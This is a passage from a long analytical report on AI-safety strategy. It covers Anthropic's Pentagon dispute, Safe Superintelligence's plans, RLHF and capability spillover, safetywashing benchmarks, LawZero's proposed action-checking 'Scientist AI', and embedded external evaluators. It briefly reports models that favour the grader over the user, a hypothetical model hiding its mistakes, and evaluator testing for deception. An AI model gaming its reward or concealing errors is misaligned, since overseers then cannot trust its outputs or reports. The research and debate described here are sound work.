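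His second reason is about timing. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he already worried that competing companies would neglect safety and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb." The Information's reporting gives this some support. A director suggested that Anthropic improve AI's image by advertising its promise in areas such as drug discovery. According to 凤凰网, Amodei refused on the spot because the subject was humanity's survival. Anthropic later ran a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

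These replies make a strong case that the warnings are sincere, but they don't show that the strategy is right. Alexander mentions Jacob Coxon, who takes the danger seriously but quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives." Sincere people can also write rules that suit them. Calvin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better too, and in his November essay he asked Congress to leave states free to go further in most areas.

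A company's decisions are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements when those decisions hurt it commercially. Amodei answered Calvin by listing nine decisions from the previous year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems against attack. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

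Calvin's own list of nine items included deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and changes that weakened Anthropic's safety policy. Amodei called the spending ordinary business. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways the public can't easily see. Both lists fit the theory that the company should stay at the frontier and also make sacrifices for safety. The theory is difficult to test from the company's record, because an ordinary ambitious company would make the same compute deals.

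### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best-documented of these costly decisions is Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused two days later. This timeline comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

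The refusal was narrow. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

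Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance was about rights more than reliability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could automatically combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI.

The government responded quickly. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Mayer Brown, *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk," a label the government had never applied to an American company. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

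It is hard to say how much this cost Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers in early March that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Anthropic later said it had lost billions of dollars in business, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, in Defense News, 2026). Trump's ban and Hegseth's separate order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic reached much further than the designation, which may explain the difference. Anthropic also had reason to emphasise its losses in court. Its revenue still grew several times over that year, so it could afford the refusal, but a smaller company might not have survived it.

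Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The designation still stood on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

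The Washington majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. This reasoning is awkward for any company that competes on safety, because much of alignment research involves shaping a model's behaviour through training.

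The dispute also shows that commercial work can increase a safety organisation's influence. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon something valuable only because it had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. A research nonprofit without military customers could have objected but would have had nothing to withhold.

But Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to the new terms, according to a news story reposted by techyes. With other suppliers available, the Pentagon had little need to give way. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. As long as the ruling stands, a company that copies Anthropic's restrictions risks a government penalty as well as a lost contract.

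### Whether rivals have copied Anthropic

The race-to-the-top argument depends on Anthropic causing its rivals to adopt safety practices. Similar safety frameworks at several companies are not enough to show this. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the similarity.

Better evidence would be a case where a rival adopted a practice after Anthropic did, before any law required it, and people at the rival said the reason was that they had lost recruits or customers. Researchers could also compare how soon different companies adopt Anthropic's practices. If recruiting drives adoption, companies that compete with Anthropic for engineers should adopt them sooner than companies that hire elsewhere.

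Dubach suggests another test, comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. Capabilities spread quickly. Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had models of that class. If Anthropic's cyber safeguards take longer than that to reach other developers, safety practices are spreading more slowly than capabilities in the area where the race to the top matters most.

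The most direct evidence so far is Amodei's account of recruiting, where he has seen the effect first-hand over several years. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become "much more interested" in a practice without adopting it.

Embedded evaluators are a more specific possible example of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September 2026, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The timing fits his theory, but other companies that now admit evaluators may be following the government rather than Anthropic. If Anthropic's example influenced the Accord, that would also support his theory, though as evidence of influence on lawmakers and officials rather than on rivals.

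Amodei's call for pacing drew faster agreement. Sam Altman publicly endorsed it within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also expressed support, 虎嗅网 reports. But these were only statements, and OpenAI cannot simply have taken the idea from Amodei's essay, because it had published its own post about pacing model development the month before.

When a practice costs sales, rivals mostly haven't followed Anthropic. OpenAI and xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Rivals advertise their looser biological safeguards. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on chips while Anthropic kept supporting them. This is a small sample, and Amodei could reasonably answer that companies take time to match one another and that most of the practices recruits ask about never make the news. For now, the evidence fits a weaker version of his theory, in which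 rivals match practices that are cheap or popular with engineers and leave the expensive ones to Anthropic. Testimony from companies that lost candidates to Anthropic could show whether the effect is stronger, but Amodei cites none.

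## The case for solving safety before selling products

A company that sells nothing can't lose customers by being careful. Sutskever tried to use this advantage when he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. He had just left OpenAI, where a nonprofit board controlled a for-profit company that capped its investors' returns. Around the time SSI launched, Fortune (2024) noted reports that Altman wanted to change that structure, which could allow OpenAI to go public.

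Safe Superintelligence's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence." The company would work on safety and capabilities "in tandem," treating both as technical problems requiring engineering and scientific breakthroughs. GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying he meant "safe like nuclear safety," as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety." GZERO Media asked whether a system that invents answers or deceives its users would still count as safe. Deception, at least, should matter even under Sutskever's narrow definition, because people can't reliably control an AI that misleads them.

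### How products could distort research

The founders wrote that their focus meant "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles," and that their business model insulated safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever gave more detail in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a company with a product has to spend much of its compute on serving customers, hire many engineers and salespeople, and have some of its researchers work on product features. It also divides its remaining research compute among more projects, such as models for different kinds of media.

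Products may also affect what researchers try to achieve. Sutskever suspects that companies want each release to score well on published tests, so their researchers design training tasks that resemble those tests. He compared the resulting models to a student who masters competitive programming by practising for 10,000 hours but has a worse career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He offered this kind of training as one possible reason why the models of 2025 did well on hard tests yet could fix a bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

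If he is right, this matters for safety as well as quality. Sutskever thinks alignment may be difficult largely because models generalise unreliably, meaning that what they learn in training doesn't carry over well to new situations. A model may then learn and pursue human values in a fragile way. Researchers who spend the months before a launch improving test scores are not working on generalisation. But customers complain when a model fails outside the tests, so selling products gives a company some reason to care about it. A company without products might chase test scores anyway, to impress investors.

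Sutskever's simplest argument is that companies in the market face a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs. Suppose researchers discover, two weeks before a launch, that a model sometimes hides its mistakes. With a rival about to release something similar, the company may lose customers by delaying the launch to find the cause. At SSI, the same researchers could keep investigating because they would have no launch deadline.

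### Sutskever's doubts about the straight shot

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw a lot of merit in avoiding day-to-day competition, but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where it can affect people's lives.

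He argued that people need to see powerful AI because they can't imagine it. He compared this to talking about being old and frail. People can try to picture it, but then they return to a life in which they are neither. He thinks most people who work on AI have the same difficulty. An essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but he considers watching an AI do those things "incomparable."

Sutskever expects that seeing powerful AI will change how people behave. He predicted that governments and the public will want to act, that fierce competitors will work together on safety, and that AI companies will become "much more paranoid." If he is right, a company that hides its strongest model may delay these changes. This argument for release differs from OpenAI's, which relies more on finding and fixing faults. It also requires less than a commercial release, since SSI could demonstrate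 a model to officials, rival companies and the public without selling it.

Sutskever said that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance," and that this might affect SSI's plans. Even under the straight-shot plan, he would release the superintelligence gradually, so the plans differ only in what the company releases first. He described something closer to a "superintelligent 15-year-old," a keen student who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, than a finished mind that can already do every job. Deployment would then include a period of trial and error.

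This makes it harder to solve safety first. If the system does much of its learning after release, SSI can't test its final behaviour beforehand. The company would need good evidence that the system will stay safe whatever it learns, or it would have to keep finding and fixing problems during deployment, much as OpenAI does now.

### SSI in 2026

SSI's conduct has changed less than its founder's views. By November 25, 2026, it had about 50 employees and had released no model, product or paper, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In July, SSI investor Gavin Baker said the company would launch a model in August, but none appeared.

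Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, invested in SSI in July and gave the company priority access to its newest hardware. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. It explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Eight months earlier, Sutskever had described SSI as a research company with some promising ideas to investigate. SSI apparently thinks at least one of them worked, but it hasn't published anything that would let others judge.

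FutureSearch estimates a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40% chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028. The 2026 estimate is not lower partly because Sutskever softened his position in the interview with Patel. But FutureSearch dates that interview to July 2026, and it took place eight months earlier. His change of mind is therefore weaker evidence of a coming release than it looks, because a year has passed without one.

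### Pressure from investors

SSI has no customers, but its investors are also a source of commercial pressure. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that some of them are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026)). This is weak evidence, because the article names no source for the claim and the launch it expected did not happen. The investors it lists include Google's parent company, Alphabet, which competes with SSI, and Nvidia, which Globes thinks will probably recover its money when SSI buys its chips.

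So far, Sutskever seems able to resist such pressure. When Meta offered to buy SSI in 2025, he refused, although Gross then left to join Meta. In another forecast, FutureSearch (2026) argues that the roughly $8 billion SSI has raised lets it stay secretive and ignore short-term demands. Investors also interfere with research less directly than customers do. They don't ask for new features every week, and anyone who bought shares in SSI knew that it planned to sell nothing for years.

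But people who invested at a valuation of $32 billion presumably expect superintelligence to make them rich, and they gain if it arrives sooner, so they have a reason to want faster capability research even if they never ask SSI to release a chatbot. The founders claimed only that SSI was insulated from short-term pressure. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said it was focusing on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself."

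### Compute without customers

Products distract a company, but they also help pay for its chips. The $8 billion that SSI has raised since 2024 is less than a sixth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Sutskever told Patel that such comparisons are misleading, because other companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then. Sutskever answered that the larger companies spread their research over many more projects.

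He also argued that researchers don't need the largest computer to show that an idea works. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips. Sutskever estimated that those 64 chips would equal about two of today's.

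These examples support his claim about discovering ideas. But he accepted that a company trying to build the best possible system benefits from much more compute, especially when its rivals use similar methods. SSI now says its research is ready to scale, so it is entering the stage where his argument for a small budget is weakest.

Nvidia's investment helps for now, but SSI may need money for a long time. In late 2025 Sutskever predicted that it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people. FutureSearch expects SSI to match the world's best models around June 2030. If investors lose patience before then, SSI may have to start selling something to stay in business, whatever its founders think about safety. Until it has a product, it also has no users to report faults.

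### Secrecy and speed

Nobody outside SSI can test its models or check its safety methods, so people have to rely on rumours. For example, unnamed experts claimed in Globes that SSI has found a way for a model to keep changing its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, as it reads. SSI has not confirmed that such a model exists. If it does, outside evaluators would want to know whether it still behaves safely when it reads more after passing a safety test.

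Secrecy may still make AI safer. Sutskever refused to discuss some of his ideas about generalisation with Patel, because companies no longer share all their machine-learning ideas freely. He also expects that when one company releases an AI that learns like a person, its rivals won't immediately know how it works, but they will see that something different is possible and try to build one too. By staying silent, SSI avoids showing them that it's possible.

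This is a good reason to keep some capability research private, but it doesn't justify hiding everything. SSI could publish work on alignment that doesn't reveal how to build stronger models. It could also host embedded evaluators, who would report on its safety measures without disclosing its methods. Neither would require SSI to sell anything, so it could have much more outside scrutiny and still follow the straight shot.

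A deeper objection is that SSI is still trying to build superintelligence quickly. Its founders promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while ensuring that safety "always remains ahead." MIRI's objection to building superintelligence therefore applies to SSI too, whether or not it has customers. Going straight to superintelligence could also give the world less warning than releasing a series of products would.

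SSI's best answer is its promise to keep safety ahead. If safety falls behind, the company can slow down without delaying a product launch or losing subscribers. But the founders did not say how they would measure whether safety was ahead. The people who decide will also be the ones who want to scale up their research, and nobody outside the company can check their judgment. Sutskever also told Patel that nobody yet knows how to build the kind of system he has in mind. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that safety research is ahead of such a system.

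Sutskever does not expect SSI alone to make superintelligence safe. He predicted that companies will eventually settle on similar alignment strategies, and he would like them to cap the power of the strongest systems, although he doesn't know how. He also said a superintelligent AI could be useful while remaining narrow, meaning very good at one kind of work.

### Science first, assistants later

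A milder way to delay products is to use AI for narrow scientific problems first and release general assistants later. In an April 2026 interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, Hassabis looked back on Google's alarm at the launch of ChatGPT and said that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold.

AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem that had been open for 50 years. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

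AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, write phishing messages or pursue a goal on somebody's computer. DeepMind could therefore give it to researchers without first learning how to align a general-purpose AI. Narrow systems like this give people some benefits while they wait for safer general systems, whereas SSI offers nothing until it has built safe superintelligence.

AlphaFold is fairly safe to share because it is narrow, but for the same reason it teaches researchers little about how to control a general system. They would still need to study general models in the laboratory. Narrow AI can also be slow to benefit patients. Hassabis is now using AlphaFold to look for new drugs at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff. In February 2026 the company's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, and it hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year.

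In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material.

Hassabis would have kept general assistants in the lab, but Google turned them into products because a competitor moved first. Abram says Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google specifically because Google promised to let it focus on scientific research. DeepMind then worked autonomously for years. The AI race gave it a central role in Google's products, and Google reorganised its leadership to turn research into products faster, according to Semafor. Hassabis now runs all of Google's work on AI, including its general assistants.

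SSI has more freedom than DeepMind had, since it has no parent company with a business to defend. But neither can stop another company from releasing a general assistant. Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and wants regulation that can keep up with the technology (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If regulators had required every company to hold back general assistants, Google would have had much less reason to turn DeepMind towards products.

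## The case for doing safety research outside the companies that build frontier models

Safe Superintelligence has no customers, but its safety researchers still work at a company that wants to build stronger AI as fast as it can. Some critics think safety researchers shouldn't work at any such company, because their work helps the company more than it helps safety.

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Managers can also tell safety staff to work on something else, and staff who refuse may lose their jobs. Ellen also doubts that safety researchers can catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more systems.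 If he is right about that, technical safety research is equally hopeless at a university, so this doubt doesn't support moving the work out of the companies.

The case for moving safety research out of these companies rests mainly on three other arguments: the research makes models more useful and so speeds up their development, a safety team makes the company look careful, and evidence of safety leads less careful people to deploy AI sooner.

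### Training from human feedback

The best-known example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and helped make chatbots usable. Without such training, a language model mostly continues text. If someone asks it for a recipe, it might produce a list of other recipe requests, because web pages contain lists like that.

To train a model with RLHF, engineers have it write two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, they train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

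$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The language model then practises on new requests, and training reinforces whatever scores well. If raters prefer a refusal to instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse. If they prefer clear, working code, it learns to write that, and the company has a better product.

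Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems because consequences are hard to judge, and he wanted to work on the fixes. But most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he first had to show that it worked. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of simulating it. Some members of the team later began applying the results to products, and OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

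Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that RLHF did not yet matter much for revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would eventually have adopted it anyway. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small share of capability progress, since there are few of them and they aren't trying to advance capabilities. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

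One commenter on the post found this hard to believe so soon after the success of ChatGPT. The commenter credited RLHF with most of that success, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment. Someone replied that ChatGPT also had a convenient chat interface and was easily accessible to the public. The two then found they agreed more than they had thought. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. The other person estimated that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The commenter still thought each dollar of the $10 billion would speed up AGI three to five times as much as an ordinary dollar of AI investment.

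These estimates are guesses based on thin evidence. The closest comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained on the answers that human reviewers had rated highest and the other trained with full RLHF. Some people in the discussion thought the RLHF model was only modestly better, and the two may also have learned from different data. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter called it "economically unviable." One outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If that guess was right, RLHF was worth more commercially than Christiano thought.

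The estimate of one to four weeks is too low if ChatGPT caused much of the AI spending that followed, but it may be about right if another company was about to release a similar chatbot anyway.

Later research supports Christiano's expectation that RLHF would leave harder problems unsolved. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models work against their developers, has studied this with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, reports that they showed that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for. Researchers can study this failure in real models partly because people like Christiano made such training practical. But companies have profited from RLHF for four years, and the problem he hoped it would help researchers reach is still unsolved.

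Moving the research out of OpenAI would not have prevented the spillover. OpenAI published the first results in 2017, so any company could use the method, just as it could have used one from a university. Working in-house mainly shortens the time from a result to a product, because the same people can work on both. Spillover depends more on which problem researchers choose than on where they work, and the amount of spillover affects how much compute a company should give to safety.

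### Safety scores that rise with capability

If a company can raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model, it can present ordinary progress as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this is possible. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, into a single capability score. To do this, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation.

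Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

| What the test should measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervision of AI on long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
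| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Fairness in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

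Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety tests in the table track general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety tests have this problem. They also criticised Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison.

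The study is better evidence about how companies can describe their work than about spillover. A high correlation shows that more capable models get better safety scores. Spillover runs in the opposite direction, from safety research to capability, and a comparison across finished models can't measure it. The study's models, which included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are also old, and the correlations may be different for 2026 models.

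Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that making models bigger won't solve, which in their results include jailbreaks, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. This advice is useful for outside groups with little compute, because companies will improve scores on the other safety problems anyway as they build better products. But outsiders have their own reasons to mislabel research. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

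### Safety teams and reputation

Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Amodei's account of recruiting supports the first of these claims, but it looks less flattering in light of Ellen's argument, because the talented people attracted by a company's safety practices may then make its models more capable.

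80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, lists jobs at AI companies. It told Ellen that it disagreed, and that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best next step for some of its readers. A commenter in the same discussion argued that if a careful person turns down a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety, and will still get almost all the publicity benefit of having a safety team.

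Ellen answered that this argument considers only one person's decision at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups all stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the companies had not kept their side of the bargain.

The commenter is probably right about most junior staff. Well-known safety researchers are harder to replace, and they do the most for a company's reputation, which is one reason their resignations attract so much attention. But they are also likely to have the most influence inside the company, so the argument about legitimacy is strongest for the people who would lose the most influence by leaving.

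### When safety research increases risk

Safety research can make a system safer and still raise the total risk if it leads a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company will deploy a very powerful system only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. Society would want a much lower limit, but the company accepts this one because it gets most of the profit and bears only a small part of the harm. Without safety research, the chance is 20%, and the company waits. Safety research reduces the chance to 4%, and the company goes ahead. The risk to the world has risen from zero to 4% because a system that is five times safer is now deployed.

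Suppose the company would have deployed the system at 20% anyway, because a rival was about to. The same research then reduces the risk from 20% to 4%. Whether the research helps depends on what the least careful company able to build the system would have done without the research.

The argument is most persuasive when safety research fixes small, visible failures and leaves a rare, disastrous one unfixed. For example, nobody will buy a household robot that sometimes injures children. If researchers fix only that problem, the company can sell the robot and fund a much more powerful successor. Both the company and its customers may also believe the main problem is solved.

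The argument is weaker when companies deploy systems despite known problems, as they do now. They keep releasing stronger models even though OpenAI's chief scientist has doubts about alignment and monitoring. Withholding safety research would then mostly make the released models more dangerous.

A related worry is that unless laws require every company to use new safety tests, careful companies will adopt them and slow down, while careless ones ignore them and take the lead.

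Neither version gives researchers much reason to leave frontier companies. An outside group that publishes a reassuring result gives it to every company, including the least careful. An in-house team can keep the result from rivals, although the company's managers have a financial reason to believe it too readily.

### What outsiders can't do

Outside researchers have rarely had full access to the strongest models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company has, since GPT-4, let independent evaluators test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they tested for risks including deception, hacking and planning for laboratory work.

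Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch the risks of internal deployment. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models and how it responds to bad behaviour. Nobody can learn these things by questioning the model. Apollo points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

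Alignment researchers need even more access than evaluators. A researcher who suspects that a reward leads a model to deceive people has to change the reward, train the model again and compare the results. For a frontier model, only the company that trains it can do this at full scale. Christiano shares Anthropic's view that the most useful safety work needs systems much closer to posing a real danger. If they are right, someone inside the companies will have to test outsiders' ideas.

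### LawZero

LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is trying to build a different kind of AI instead of studying the companies' models. It started in Montreal with about $30 million from philanthropic donors. Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own, unlike the agents that frontier companies are building. It would suggest explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, along with its uncertainty.

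A company could use such a system to check an agent. Before each action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and other software blocks the action if the probability is too high. Bengio hopes that an AI that only predicts will have no motive to lie about the risk.

The checker would have to understand an action at least as well as the agent proposing it, so it would eventually need to be about as capable as a frontier model. LawZero's starting budget was less than a thousandth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Bengio plans to show that the method works on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. LawZero can choose its research without commercial pressure, but it may need a frontier company's help to finish it.

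Its independence doesn't prevent spillover either. Companies with a reliable checker could sell agents for jobs that are too risky to give to agents today. Someone could also turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators of late 2026 grew out of looser arrangements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, had access to companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

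In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, describes a team of six people whose findings Anthropic can't veto.

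OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. The terms differ considerably. This report takes the terms for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the company's announcement.

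| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its risk assessments | Non-public information, though METR can say whether the redactions matter |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
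| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, for six weeks | A report on released models | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons from the work as it progresses | Confidential information |

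Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but can't publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce accepts no payment, and it will give the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board its full findings, including results on unreleased models that the public won't see.

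Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. That could make OpenAI's models safer, but it could also make training more efficient, so the spillover argument applies to Goodfire almost as much as to an in-house team.

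METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside researchers can learn when a company gives them access. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

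They also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. An outsider who could only test Claude would not have found this difference.

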